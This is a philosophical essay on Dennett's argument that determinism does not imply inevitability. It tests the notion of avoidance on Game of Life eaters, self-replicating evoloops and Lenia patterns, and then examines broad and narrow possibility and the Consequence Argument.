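Coyne objects to where the response comes from, and the philosopher Alfred Mele has made a related point about choices. Fischer describes Mele's example of Ann and Beth, two women with the same psychology, but a neuroscientist induced some of Beth's crucial mental states. Mele uses the example to argue that a person's history matters to whether she is autonomous. In his reply to critics, Dennett objects that such thought experiments rely on "mere logical or conceptual possibility".

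Avoidance does not seem to depend on history in this way, whoever is right about autonomy. If a surgeon had installed the batter's reflexes the night before, the batter would still have avoided the ball, because it would have hit him if he hadn't ducked. Mele's cases bear on a later step, from a creature that avoids harm to a person whose choices are her own. They suggest that for that step Dennett may need to explain how a creature acquired its abilities, though he doesn't need to for avoidance.

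### Abilities in a timeless picture

Brincker's objection starts from a part of Dennett's view that she likes, his account of freedom as a set of abilities that developed gradually, over evolutionary time and over each person's life. He also denies that a decision happens at an instant, and writes that free will has to be "smeared out over time". But when he turns to determinism, Brincker says, time disappears. He has us imagine a world as a series of complete, instantaneous states, all laid out at once, as if seen from outside time. From that viewpoint nothing is ever open and nothing comes into being, so it is hard to see how there could be any dodging, which means doing something before it is too late.

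Dennett's answer, quoted in the London Review of Books, is that the confusion comes from trying to hold two perspectives at once. From a timeless, God's-eye perspective nothing changes, while from the perspective of an engaged agent things change and agents change to meet them. The reviewer replies that this makes freedom seen from one perspective compatible with determinism seen from another, which is not the same as making freedom compatible with determinism.

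Dennett does not need two perspectives, at least for avoidance. If the pitch were a strip of film lying on a table, every frame would be there at once and nothing would move. The batter would still be upright in the early frames and crouching in the later ones, and that difference is all that a change in his posture requires. A strip could likewise show a lineage that lacks a dodging reflex in its early frames and has one in its later frames. A dodge takes time, but it can occupy many frames, just as an eater takes four steps to destroy a glider.

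The strip shows the batter ducking and the ball missing him. To say that he avoided being hit, we have to compare it with a second strip, on which he does not duck and the ball hits him. Avoidance is a relation between the two strips, much as being tall for a jockey is a relation between one man and other jockeys. We choose the second strip, but the facts about the two strips then determine whether he avoided the ball.

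Brincker also questions the assumption that reality has a bottom level at which nothing is hidden. Dennett says of the Life world that "there is no backstage". She suggests that our world may have no such level, and that its laws may have evolved. If so, a grid with one fixed rule is a poor guide to how living things came to act for themselves. This is a serious doubt about how much the Life world can teach us about our own, but a weaker objection to the argument about inevitability, which needs only one deterministic world with avoidance in it. Brincker also allows that Dennett's kind of free will may well be compatible with determinism.

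She also observes that our recognising a glider has no effect on the grid, since the rule responds only to cells. That is correct, but a guard is made of cells, so its presence affects what happens next. We have to imagine what the baseball would have done if no one had ducked, whereas in the Life world anyone can delete the guard, run the same grid again, and see whether the glider gets through.

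## Cellular-automaton patterns that survive threats

Dennett's argument starts from the premise that some deterministic worlds contain avoiders. His examples are largely imaginary, such as a creature that computes what is about to hit it. But for more than fifty years people have been finding and building real patterns in Life and other cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one fixed local rule. Many of these patterns survive encounters that destroy others, and we can check whether any of them survives by avoiding harm.

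A strict test for avoidance has four conditions:

- Threat: something in the pattern's surroundings would destroy it if it did not respond.
- Response: the threat sets off a change in the pattern that would not otherwise have happened.
- Rescue: the pattern survives because of that change.
- History: the response is there because a designer wanted this effect, or because selection favoured patterns that had it.

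The threat, response and rescue conditions only spell out the definition of an avoider. As with the dodged baseball, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the response. The history condition goes beyond the definition, since even a batter with surgically installed reflexes avoids the ball. But a soap bubble that drifts aside in front of a moving hand also meets those three conditions, and many people will feel that it avoided nothing, because no part of the bubble is there to keep it from bursting. An example that also meets the history condition should satisfy them.

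### The eater and the glider

The ordinary eater is a fishhook-shaped pattern of seven live cells. Bill Gosper discovered in 1971 that it can destroy other objects, according to LifeWiki's *Eater 1/Snippet*. In the diagrams below, the eater is at the upper right and a glider arrives from the lower left.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
......##   ......##   ......##   ......##   ......##
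......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.
....#.#.   ....#.#.   ...##.#.   ....#.#.   ....#.#.
....##..   ...###..   .....#..   ....##..   ....##..
.##.....   .###....   .#......   ........   ........
#.#.....   ..##....   ...#....   ..#.....   ........
..#.....   .#......   ..#.....   ........   ........
```

At step 0 the glider and the eater do not touch, but two dead cells in the gap between them each have three live neighbours, some in each pattern. Both cells therefore come alive at step 1 and form the bridge. Neither would have come alive if only one of the patterns had been there.

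The bridge overcrowds the area, and by step 2 five cells have died of what Gardner (1970) called overpopulation: both cells of the bridge, two cells of the glider, and the cell at the eater's lower left corner. Three scattered cells of the glider remain at step 2, one at step 3, and none at step 4.

The eater recovers because of a single extra cell. At step 1, a dead cell just to the left of the eater has three live neighbours, two in the eater and one in the bridge, so it becomes live at step 2. It is then the third live neighbour of the missing corner, which comes back at step 3. The extra cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies at step 3. The eater has its old shape back by then, but LifeWiki gives the recovery time as four generations, which is how long the last trace of the glider takes to disappear.

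Without the extra cell, the damage would have destroyed the eater. If we delete that cell at step 2 and apply the rule again, the corner does not come back, the rest of the eater falls apart, and the grid is empty six steps later. The glider also triggered the response, because the extra cell needed a neighbour in the bridge, which would not exist without the glider.

### A shield and a reflector

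A block is a two-by-two square that never changes when left alone. If a block replaces the eater, with its lower left corner where the eater's was, and the same glider comes in along the same path, the same bridge forms and dies, and the block loses its two left-hand cells. Two steps later, the grid is empty.

A builder could still use the block as a shield, since the glider never gets past it. But the shield works only once, so a second glider on the same path would hit whatever was behind it. The block is not an avoider here, because it does nothing to save itself.

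A block does better against some other objects. Johnston and Greene give the example of a block eating a beehive, a stationary pattern of six cells. Working through the steps by hand shows that the block loses two of its four cells to overcrowding at the second step, has three cells in an L shape at the third and fourth, and is a complete block again at the fifth. The beehive is gone two steps later. Whether a pattern avoids destruction therefore depends on what hits it and from where, so calling it an "avoider" is shorthand for saying that it avoids a particular threat.

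The eater has the same kind of limits. The ordinary eater has one way of recovering from a glider, and a glider on a slightly different path destroys it, whereas a batter can adjust to the pitch. In the 1970s, Dave Buckingham found a larger eater that can deal with gliders on four adjacent paths. It takes longer to recover from each glider but, according to *eater2 (2)*, a page in an online collection of Life patterns, it can eat a glider in a position that would destroy the ordinary eater.

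A reflector redirects a glider instead of destroying it. One reflector, the buckaroo, uses an eater to stabilize one end of a queen bee shuttle, a pattern that repeats every thirty steps. Once per cycle, the shuttle produces a short-lived group of cells. A glider that meets this group at the right moment leaves in a new direction without disrupting the shuttle.

The buckaroo looks more like it is dodging than the eater does, since it deflects the glider and suffers no damage. But every thirty steps it produces the cells that deflect gliders, whether or not a glider is coming. It therefore fails on response, and the cells are not there if a glider arrives at another point in the cycle.

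### Who put the eater there?

The eater meets the criteria of threat, response and rescue, but it fails the history criterion, at least when we consider it alone. LifeWiki ranks it as the thirteenth most common still life (a pattern that does not change), and eaters appear on their own when random grids settle down. Nobody designed the eater's shape to withstand gliders, and no process selected eaters for that ability. Gosper discovered what the shape could do, much as someone might find that a stone makes a good doorstop.

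The answer changes when a builder includes an eater in a larger construction. According to Life Lexicon's *Eater5*, builders often put a compound eater, which takes gliders from two directions, along the edges of glider paths. The whole construction, including the eater, meets all four conditions. A stray glider would otherwise wreck it, the glider triggers the eater's reaction, the construction survives because of that reaction, and the builder included the eater because they expected stray gliders.

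This is the case Dennett described, and it is common in Life constructions. But an eater does nothing until it has lost a piece of itself. None of the patterns above detects a glider in advance and moves out of its way, though Life's rule permits such a pattern.

### Loops that evolve

A person designed the construction with an eater, so one could object that all the foresight is the designer's. Dennett replies that evolution can produce such patterns without foresight. Hiroki Sayama showed in the late 1990s that evolution can happen in a deterministic cellular automaton.

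*A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space* (Sayama, 1999) describes small loops, called evoloops, that copy themselves in a deterministic cellular automaton. Each cell has nine possible states instead of Life's two, and its next state depends on its own state and those of the four cells that share a side with it. Sayama developed the rule from a self-copying loop that Christopher Langton published in 1984.

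Salzberg, Antony and Sayama describe in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops* how a loop copies itself. The loop is a rectangular ring with an outer sheath, and the signals that circulate inside it work as genes. One kind of signal makes an arm grow straight out from the loop, and a pair of another kind makes the arm turn left. After three turns, the arm runs into its own root. The tip and root join, a new loop separates with its own copy of the signals, and the rest of the arm shrinks back into the parent.

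Loops also die. When a cell is in a situation outside the normal copying cycle, usually because space has run out, it can enter a state that spreads through the connected structure and erases it. Loops also mutate, because a collision during copying can change the order of the genes in the new loop.

Sayama included nothing in the evoloop rule to promote evolution, but the loops evolved anyway. Small loops copy themselves faster, and the population moved towards the smallest size that can reproduce. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) point out in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that this is Darwinian evolution, and that it always plays out the same way from the same starting grid. Natural selection needs variation, but the variation need not come from chance. In evoloops it comes from collisions that the starting grid determines. Dennett can therefore include natural selection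 in a deterministic world without adding anything to it.

Loops of the same size can have different gene sequences. Salzberg and colleagues calculated that the number of workable sequences for a loop of size n is the number of ways to choose n − 2 things from 2n − 2, which is 15 at size 4, 210 at size 6, and more than two billion at size 18. When they made the fifteen smallest kinds compete in pairs, some survived clearly better than others. In a run that started from a single loop of size 8, the loops shrank to size 4 and then kept changing, and the kinds that took over formed denser colonies and survived better against competitors.

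So selection in a deterministic world can favour patterns that hold out against rivals, which is the sort of history the test requires. It is less clear that these loops respond to threats. A kind that survives because its colonies are dense may behave no differently when a rival arrives. When a loop does react to trouble, it dissolves, which helps the population by freeing space for others but does not save the loop itself from harm.

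### Self-protection among loops

In *Self-Protection and Diversity in Self-Replicating Cellular Automata* (2004), Sayama gave evoloops the self-protection they had lacked, trying three mechanisms for it. He defined self-protection as an organism's ability to protect itself from outside attacks. Ordinary evoloop populations tend to end up with one or a few kinds of very small loops, and he wanted to know whether more kinds would survive if the loops could defend themselves.

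Simulations indicated that the new mechanisms increased diversity, most strongly when the protection was moderate, meaning that both the attacker and the loop under attack survived.

This is probably because both weak and strong protection let some loops overrun the rest. Without enough protection, the fastest copiers take over, as they did in the original world. If the defence destroys attackers, the best-defended loops can take over, since every encounter removes a rival and frees space. An encounter that leaves both loops in place gives neither of them this advantage.

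Salzberg and colleagues reached a similar result by weakening the advantage of being small. They gave loops a gene sequence that mutation never breaks up, so no viable descendant could be smaller than size 15. At that size, a small difference in length matters less. One population went through 7,106 kinds of loop, 58 of which could copy themselves. Its most common kind kept changing for more than six million steps, until the population happened to die out.

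The self-protecting loops meet the conditions of threat, response and rescue almost by definition, since Sayama built them to survive attacks from other loops. Their history is one of design. Sayama wrote new sets of rules for the self-protecting models, so the protection belongs to the physics of their world. The ordinary evoloop's genes control when the arm grows and when it turns, and evolution did not add a gene for defence. A sceptic could compare these loops to ice, which floats because of how water behaves and which nobody would credit with avoiding anything.

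The comparison with ice is unfair in one way, because ice floats all the time, while a self-protecting loop responds when another loop attacks it. But the comparison does show that we can credit either the pattern or the rule. The choice is easier when many different patterns follow the same rule and only some survive, as in Life, where a glider destroys a block but not an eater.

Sayama and Nehaniv also mention that in 2013 Huang and colleagues proposed loops that adapt their shapes to the space around them. An ordinary evoloop dissolves when it runs out of room. The adaptive loops come closer to what we normally mean by avoiding trouble, since they survive by behaving differently than they would in open space.

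### Patterns trained among obstacles

The patterns that look most like animals come from Lenia, a family of cellular automata that Bert Chan developed from the Game of Life. A Lenia cell can have any value between 0 and 1, and it takes account of a much wider neighbourhood. At each step the rule computes a weighted sum x of the values around the cell, and converts it into growth or decay:

```
G(x) = 2 · exp( −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) ) − 1
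```

When x equals μ, the result is 1 and the cell grows. As x moves away from μ in either direction, the result falls towards −1 and the cell decays. This resembles the Game of Life, where isolated and crowded cells both die. μ sets the value of x at which the cell grows fastest, and σ sets how far x can move from μ before the cell starts to decay.

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024; journal version in *Science Advances*, 2025), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues looked for Lenia rules under which a pattern could move through a field of obstacles and stay in one piece. Earlier researchers had found most moving patterns by hand, and such patterns usually break when they run into things. Hamon and colleagues report that researchers studying gliders in Life had found the same.

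The obstacles are discs on a separate layer of the grid. A fixed rule destroys any live matter that grows into a disc, but the disc has no effect on cells even slightly further away. A pattern can therefore detect an obstacle only through damage to its own shape, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch rather than sight.

Each candidate rule combined ten growth rules, with 132 adjustable numbers in total, and the starting shape could also vary. A search program looked for good rules by repeating the same cycle many times. It picked a target position on the grid, usually a little further from the start than earlier patterns had reached. It then took the stored rule whose pattern had come closest to that position and adjusted the numbers so that the live matter would form a small disc at the target after fifty steps. The left half of the grid was clear, and the right half contained eight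 obstacles, which the program placed at random for each trial.

The program scored each pattern only on how closely the final grid matched a disc at the target, with no separate score for turning, dodging or surviving. A pattern that obstacles had torn apart could not match the disc, so the scoring favoured patterns that recovered from damage and kept moving.

Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting shape, and 486 of these gave a moving pattern that stayed together. Hamon and colleagues put each moving pattern through fifty trials of 2,000 steps, with 23 obstacles in random places and one directly in its path. A pattern survived a trial if it did not die out, spread across the grid, or break into separate pieces. Of the 486 patterns, 261 survived at least 95 percent of their trials. With the same amount of computing, a purely random search tried 117,000 combinations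 and found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which met that standard.

Two thirds of the random search's moving patterns passed this test, compared with a little over half of the trained ones. So surviving stationary obstacles is not very hard for a pattern that can already move and hold together, and the test shows little about what the training achieved. Hamon and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles are more useful, because none of the patterns had met such obstacles during the search. For each source, the table gives the average share of trials survived by the ten patterns that moved fastest among stationary obstacles, counting only patterns that passed the first test.

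| Obstacle speed (cells per step) | Trained search | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

These differences are large, but they describe a select group. The average for all 91 fast patterns was lower, at 0.81 against obstacles that move one cell per step, 0.34 against those that move two and 0.12 against those that move three. Even the ten best patterns died in most trials against the fastest obstacles.

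Hamon and colleagues repeated the search without obstacles to test whether the original patterns did better because they had trained among obstacles or just because the search had made them fast. The new patterns were faster in open space but much worse at surviving obstacles, especially moving ones, and they did worse than the original patterns even at equal speed. This is good evidence that the original patterns can recover because the search kept changing the rules to favor patterns that could get past obstacles.

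The experimenters also cut a piece out of one of the patterns by hand, with no obstacle on the grid. The pattern grew back and changed direction, so it turns in response to damage, whatever the cause. That fits the way obstacles work in this world. It also makes the response condition easy to check, because the pattern would have kept going in the same direction without the damage.

Showing that a pattern survives because of its response is harder in Lenia than in Life. In Life, we could delete the one cell that carried out the repair and watch the eater die. In a Lenia pattern, the same cells do the moving, recovering and turning, so there is no separate part to remove. Hamon and colleagues can compare patterns that recover with others that do not, but the others follow different rules, because the search adjusted the rule and the starting shape together. The comparison is still informative,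 like comparing a species that has a reflex with one that lacks it, but it is weaker evidence than running the same world twice with one change.

The patterns avoid destruction in a deterministic world, but their survival does not depend on determinism. Hamon and colleagues chose obstacle positions at random before each trial, and after that the rule determined everything that happened. When they instead let each cell update only at random moments, on average once every five steps, the ten best patterns still survived every trial.

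In the journal version, Hamon and colleagues describe the behaviour as "obstacle avoidance", but the patterns do run into the obstacles, and they have to. In Steward's terms, the fate they avoid is being destroyed by an obstacle, just as a boxer who takes a punch and stays on his feet has avoided a knockout.

### The scores, and what a sceptic can still deny

The table sets the cases against the four conditions. For the eater, the block and the reflector, the threat is a glider.

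| Pattern | Threat | Response | Rescue | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eater alone, on the path shown | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Construction with an eater built in | yes | yes | yes | yes, by design |
| Block in the eater's place | yes | no | no | no |
| Buckaroo reflector | depends on the path | no | no | yes, by design |
| Ordinary evoloop that runs out of space | yes | yes | no, it dissolves | yes, but to free space |
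| Self-protecting evoloop | yes | yes | yes | yes, by design of the rules |
| Lenia pattern trained among obstacles | yes | yes | probably | yes, by a search program |

Dennett needs only one pattern that avoids harm, and the construction with an eater is enough. Anyone who denies that it avoids the wreck must dispute something other than the facts about the grid.

One objection is that where a pattern begins and ends depends on the observer. Eaters and loops are not part of the rule, and Salzberg and Sayama acknowledge in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* that in such worlds even the separation between a loop and its environment depends on the observer. In Lenia the observer also has to decide when a pattern has died, and Hamon and colleagues had to choose a maximum size and a pass mark. Which patterns they called agents depended on such choices. In the preprint, any pattern that held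 together counted as an "agent". In the journal version, most of these became "moving stable solitons" (a soliton is a single compact body that keeps its form), and only patterns that survived 95 percent of the obstacle trials counted as sensorimotor agents.

We choose which cells count as a pattern, but that does not make the results arbitrary. Once we specify the seven cells we mean by "the eater", the rule determines whether that shape is still there after the glider arrives. Someone could draw a silly boundary, such as one around half an eater and some nearby empty cells, and then nothing interesting would survive. This would not change what happens to the whole eater.

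A sceptic can also object that survival does not matter to these patterns, which seems right. An eater has no more at stake than a fuse, and calling its destruction a harm means only that the pattern could have lasted but did not. Readers who think that only a creature with interests can be harmed will say that these patterns prevent their own destruction without avoiding harm. They can still accept that some things in deterministic worlds survive because they react to threats, and Dennett's argument can start from that claim.

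A stronger objection is that these patterns have a limited range of responses. The eater reacts in only one way, to a glider on one path. The Lenia patterns are more flexible, since they recover from obstacles of many sizes and at several speeds, but they too respond only to damage that has already happened. A batter sees the ball coming, responds to where it will be, and can avoid being touched. None of the patterns in the table does this, so they support the premise that deterministic worlds contain avoiders, but not the further claim that such worlds contain things that foresee dangers. People support that claim better if our own world is deterministic, but the point of using Life was to avoid relying on that assumption.

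Some researchers prefer to measure degrees of agency rather than argue over whether a pattern has it. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes information measures for how much of a system's behaviour comes from the system itself, and applies them to a toy experiment in Life. Such measures might distinguish the eater from the Lenia patterns more finely than four yes-or-no conditions can. They would not settle whether avoidance needs foresight, because that depends on what we mean by "avoidance".

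Hamon and colleagues propose adding further demands to the Lenia world, such as a need for food or for some kind of memory with which a pattern could anticipate later disturbances. This could bring the patterns closer to Dennett's batter. A pattern that had learned to expect a second obstacle soon after the first could turn before touching it. The pattern would have to carry a trace of its past in its shape, because Lenia's cells respond only to what is near them and there is nowhere else to keep it.

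## Austin's missed putt and what could have happened

An eater that survives a glider has avoided destruction. To conclude that something in the eater's world was not inevitable, Dennett also needs that destruction to have been possible, even though the starting grid and the rule allowed only survival. In the third chapter of *Freedom Evolves*, he argues that it makes sense to call such an outcome possible, and his main example is a golfer who misses a putt.

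In a footnote to his essay *Ifs and Cans*, J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher known for his close attention to ordinary language, imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He does not mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it under different conditions. That may be true, but he is talking about "conditions as they precisely were". He adds that "further experiments may confirm my belief that I could have done it".

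Golfers often say they could have holed a putt they missed, and determinism seems to make this false. If determinism is true, the exact state of the world just before the stroke, together with the laws of nature, allows only a miss. A compatibilist who wants to defend the golfer's remark has to find a sense in which Austin could still have holed the putt.

### Which worlds to count

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, look for this sense using possible worlds, meaning complete ways the universe might be. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a world is a function that assigns 1 to every point of space and time that contains matter and 0 to every other point. Modern physics is far more complicated, but the model fits the Life world perfectly, with cells in place of points and steps in place of moments. Most of these functions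 describe worlds that break the laws of nature, and the rest describe the physically possible worlds.

A claim about what could have happened is then a claim about some set of worlds, X:

```
E could have happened:   E happens in at least one world in X
E had to happen:         E happens in every world in X
```

Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in at least one world in X, so the answer depends on which worlds X includes. Taylor and Dennett warn against including too many. Even if Austin is a hopeless golfer, he holes the putt easily in some physically possible worlds where he has had years of lessons, but that is no reason to say he could have holed it. The worlds in X therefore have to be very similar to ours.

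The possible worlds we consider can also be too similar to ours. Dennett's "narrow method" admits only worlds that are identical to the actual one at some moment just before the putt. If determinism is true, only the actual world qualifies, and Austin misses in it. An event is narrowly possible if it happens in a world this method admits. Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to use such a small set of worlds, and they would also admit worlds that differ slightly from ours, say in the angle of a blade of grass. If the ball drops in at least one of them, Austin could have holed the putt in the sense of broad possibility.

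Dennett thinks the narrow method makes nonsense of ordinary claims about what things can do. We say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots can do 25, but by the narrow method it can do only 20, because its engines must stay exactly as they are now. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), Austin's footnote has a similar problem. If he means only conditions exactly as they were, further experiments are meaningless, because any later putt takes place in different conditions.

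### Ten Life worlds

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. A and B are constructions in the Life world, each on its own grid with one approaching glider. For each construction, we set up ten starting grids that differ only in the glider's lane, the diagonal path it travels along. In every lane, the glider would wreck a construction that did not respond.

| Lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
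|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A survives | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B survives | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose the actual glider takes lane 5, so both constructions survive. The narrow set for each construction contains only the world with a glider in lane 5, so by the narrow method neither could have been wrecked, and A and B come out the same. If X contains all ten worlds, the glider could have wrecked either construction, but it wrecks A in only one world and B in six, a difference a builder would want to know about.

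If the glider takes lane 8, it wrecks A but not B. By the narrow method, A could not have survived and B could not have failed, so B looks like the better avoider. By the broad method, A could have survived, because it survives in nine worlds out of ten. A builder who looked at the wreckage and said that A could have survived would be making the same kind of claim about A that Austin made about his missed putt.

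The broad verdicts depend on which worlds we include in X. If X contains only lanes 4 to 6, A survives in every world, so its wreck in lane 5 was impossible after all. If X also contains grids in which someone has put an extra eater beside B, B may survive in lanes where it would otherwise die, much as Austin might have holed his putt if he had taken golf lessons. Taylor and Dennett admit that their notion of similarity is vague and say that our thinking about such matters is vague too.

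They do offer guidelines for choosing X, the set of possible worlds to consider, for sentences with "would", such as "If you had tripped Arthur, he would have fallen." X should include worlds where you trip him and worlds where you don't, worlds where he falls and worlds where he stays upright, and these worlds should otherwise be close to the actual one. The guidelines are sensible for "would", but we can't use them for "could", because choosing X to include worlds where Arthur falls automatically makes "Arthur could have fallen" true.

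A third construction, C, poses a different problem because it survives in all ten lanes, each time by responding to the glider. C therefore avoids being wrecked, but it isn't wrecked in any world in X. The better an avoider is, the harder it is to find a nearby world in which it fails. So even in the broad sense, not everything avoidable could have come about. This doesn't defeat Dennett's argument, because he needs only one avoided fate that could have come about, and the wreck that A narrowly escapes in lane 5 is one. But it is odd for his argument to depend on avoiders that sometimes fail.

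### What the repaired argument proves

Steward uses the two kinds of possibility to build the best version of Dennett's argument that she can. She marks "could" with a B when it has the broad sense and an N when it has the narrow one. With the two premises she thinks Dennett left out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So some deterministic worlds contain avoided fates.
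3. Whatever is avoided is avoidable.
4. Whatever is avoidable could(B) have come about. (added)
5. So some deterministic worlds contain avoided fates that could(B) have come about.
6. Where avoided fates could(B) have come about, not everything that happens is inevitable. (added)
7. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
8. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that there is "exactly one physically possible future." That is a claim about worlds identical to ours at some moment, while "the glider could have wrecked A" is a claim about worlds that are merely similar to ours, so both can be true.

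"Inevitable" must also be marked N or B, because calling an event inevitable means roughly that nothing else could have happened, and "could" has both senses. A's survival in lane 5 was inevitable(N), since it happens in the only world in the narrow set, but not inevitable(B), since A does not survive in lane 8. The argument therefore shows only that determinism does not imply inevitability(B). Determinism does imply inevitability(N), and the proof takes one line. Steward argues that Dennett allows "possible" both a narrow and a broad sense but relies on etymology to keep "inevitable" broad.

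The broad sense of "inevitable" is in ordinary use, though, which supports it better than etymology does. When historians argue about whether the First World War was inevitable, they are asking whether it would have happened even if the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turning in Sarajevo. A historian who thinks it would not have happened can still accept determinism. Dennett is right that, in this sense, plenty of events in a deterministic world are not inevitable.

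But avoiders do nothing to establish this. A blinker alternates forever, but without one of its end cells it dies in a single step, so the blinker's survival is not inevitable(B) either. Any two similar grids with different futures are enough, and incompatibilists have never doubted that such grids exist. They claim that, if determinism is true, things had to go as they did given exactly the conditions that held. Steward says this is what worries people about determinism, and that Dennett needs to explain why they should stop worrying once they learn what would have been possible in slightly different conditions.

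### The Basic Argument

The incompatibilist's case for the narrow sense is the Basic Argument, more often called the Consequence Argument. *A master argument for incompatibilism?* lists two further names, the "incompatibility argument" and the "unavoidability argument". Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, reproduces the version in *Freedom Evolves*, which goes roughly like this:

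1. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the distant past completely fix whether I go or stay.
2. The laws of nature and the distant past are not up to me.
3. So things that are not up to me completely fix whether I go or stay.
4. I act freely, in the sense that matters for morality, only when what I do is up to me.
5. So my going or staying is not free.

Dennett compares this with an argument that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there were any mammals, there would have to have been infinitely many. There have been only finitely many, so there are none. The argument fails because mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals. Dennett thinks a self develops gradually too. On his view, my choice today is up to me because the recent choices that led to it were up to me, and so on back, though not forever.

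Gustafsson replies that the argument about mammals goes back one generation at a time, and that the many small steps obscure its mistake, as in the old puzzle about taking grains from a heap. The Consequence Argument has no such steps, since under determinism the distant past and the laws entail today's choice directly. This seems right, and the Life world supports it. Working out the grid at step 400 from the grid at step 0 does go step by step, but every step is exact, so no vague boundary can break the chain. Gustafsson suspects that Dennett had in mind Galen Strawson's argument that to be responsible for a choice I must be responsible for its causes, and for their causes, and so on. Strawson's argument and the Consequence Argument are both called the Basic Argument.

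Taylor and Dennett also object to van Inwagen's 1975 version. According to Ackermans (2017), in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument*, van Inwagen assumes that if I have the power to cause one event, and every possible world that contains it also contains a second event, then I have the power to cause the second event too. Suppose I stayed at home but had the power to go out. If determinism is true, every possible world in which I go out has a different distant past or different laws. So I would have the power to cause the past or the laws to be different, which is absurd.

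Taylor and Dennett reply that causing something means doing what was necessary for it. A singer can cause a solo to take place, since it would not take place without her. Every world that contains her solo contains sound in the hall, but she does not cause there to be sound in the hall if the audience is coughing anyway. So van Inwagen's assumption fails. Fischer answered in 2005 that the argument is valid if causing means doing something sufficient, while conceding that this is not quite the everyday idea. Ackermans shows how far it is from the everyday idea by pointing out that if the sun is shining at noon, almost anything I do then will count as causing it to shine.

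Gustafsson's *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (2020) argues that Taylor and Dennett's objection does not work against a better and more standard version of the argument. In *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, a page on Dennett's website, Taylor and Dennett announced a rebuttal and explained that the journal *Analysis* would not consider it because its authors could not reasonably be made anonymous. According to Gustafsson, they were by then defending a different position, which rejects the fixity of the past. They say that if I had gone instead of staying, the past would have been different, at least shortly before. Gustafsson finds that fairly convincing, but says it does not follow that I was able to act in such a way that the past would have been different.

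None of this damages the argument much. It relies on the idea that I can do something only if I can do it starting from the past as it actually was, and any version that keeps this idea will reach the same conclusion.

### Does the past have to stay fixed?

In his 2005 reply to Dennett, Fischer expressed this idea as the principle that an agent has the power to do something only if doing it can be an extension of the actual past, with the laws of nature held fixed. If determinism is true, the actual past has only one extension, so the principle implies that nobody has the power to do anything except what they actually do.

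In his review of *Freedom Evolves*, Fischer had already defended the principle on the ground that we plan by picturing paths that branch off one past. If we rejected it, we would have to picture a different past behind each path, which he calls "as unintuitive as it is unlovely". He accepts that the narrow kind of possibility is not always the relevant one. Scientists do not know every detail of the past, so they sensibly ask what the laws of nature allow. But he denies that this makes the narrow kind unimportant to our freedom.

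Dennett replies in *Freedom Evolves* that replaying identical conditions is a policy "never followed by serious investigators of possibility", and that it could not satisfy anyone's curiosity. He is right, because running the lane 5 grid a hundred times gives the same result every time, and we learn nothing about A after the first run. We find out how good A is at surviving by moving the glider to other lanes. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge can carry a heavy lorry also varies the conditions.

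Dennett also says that the burden of proof lies with those who demand the narrow kind. In *Natural Freedom* (2005), he complains that Fischer's principle takes the actual past as given "down to the last electron" without any motive. He adds that refuting every version of the Basic Argument would be impossible, so he and Taylor dealt with the version that uses what they consider the right notion of causation. He waits for someone to show that they have left out something important.

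Ackermans observes that this is not enough, because Fischer has offered a motive that comes from deliberation rather than from the study of abilities. Someone planning a drive to the hospital wants to know whether there is a road from where she is now. If the bridge on that road has collapsed, it does not help her that it still stands in some similar world.

But the collapsed bridge differs from a determined choice, because it stops her even if she sets out. If the road is clear and determinism is true, she will arrive if she sets out, but the past has settled whether she does. Fischer would say that if the past has settled that she stays at home, setting out is no more open to her than crossing the missing bridge. A compatibilist would say that only the bridge is an obstacle. Counting worlds will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which worlds to count.

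Philosophical Disquisitions offers an argument in favour of Dennett. Suppose the narrow set did contain two futures, so that exactly the same past could lead either to her going or to her staying. Her character, reasons and deliberation could not explain the difference, because they are all part of the past that both futures share. It would then be hard to see why the difference should make her more responsible for what she did. Libertarians have replies to this, but it is a good reason to doubt that narrow alternatives would give people the control they want.

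Ackermans tries to keep Fischer's picture by changing what "the past" means. When we deliberate, we hold fixed only what we know, because we never know the whole past. Under determinism, what a woman knows on Friday evening is usually consistent both with her going out on Saturday and with her staying in, so both paths branch off the past as she knows it. This describes deliberation well, and it explains why determinism would make no difference to how deliberating feels. But Ackermans offers consistency with what she knows as a necessary condition for having an option, so meeting it does not show that she has one. If someone has locked her in without her knowledge, her leaving is consistent with everything she knows, but she cannot leave.

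Dennett is more willing to compromise than his talk of the burden of proof suggests. In a passage of the book that the London Review of Books reviewer calls crucial, he tells hard determinists that they may come to think that free will as they understand it does not exist, but that something rather like it does. He says this view is perhaps "only terminologically different" from his own. The reviewer replies that, if so, what Dennett calls being free is just what the hard determinist calls being determined, and finds little comfort in that.

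### An ability that Austin really had

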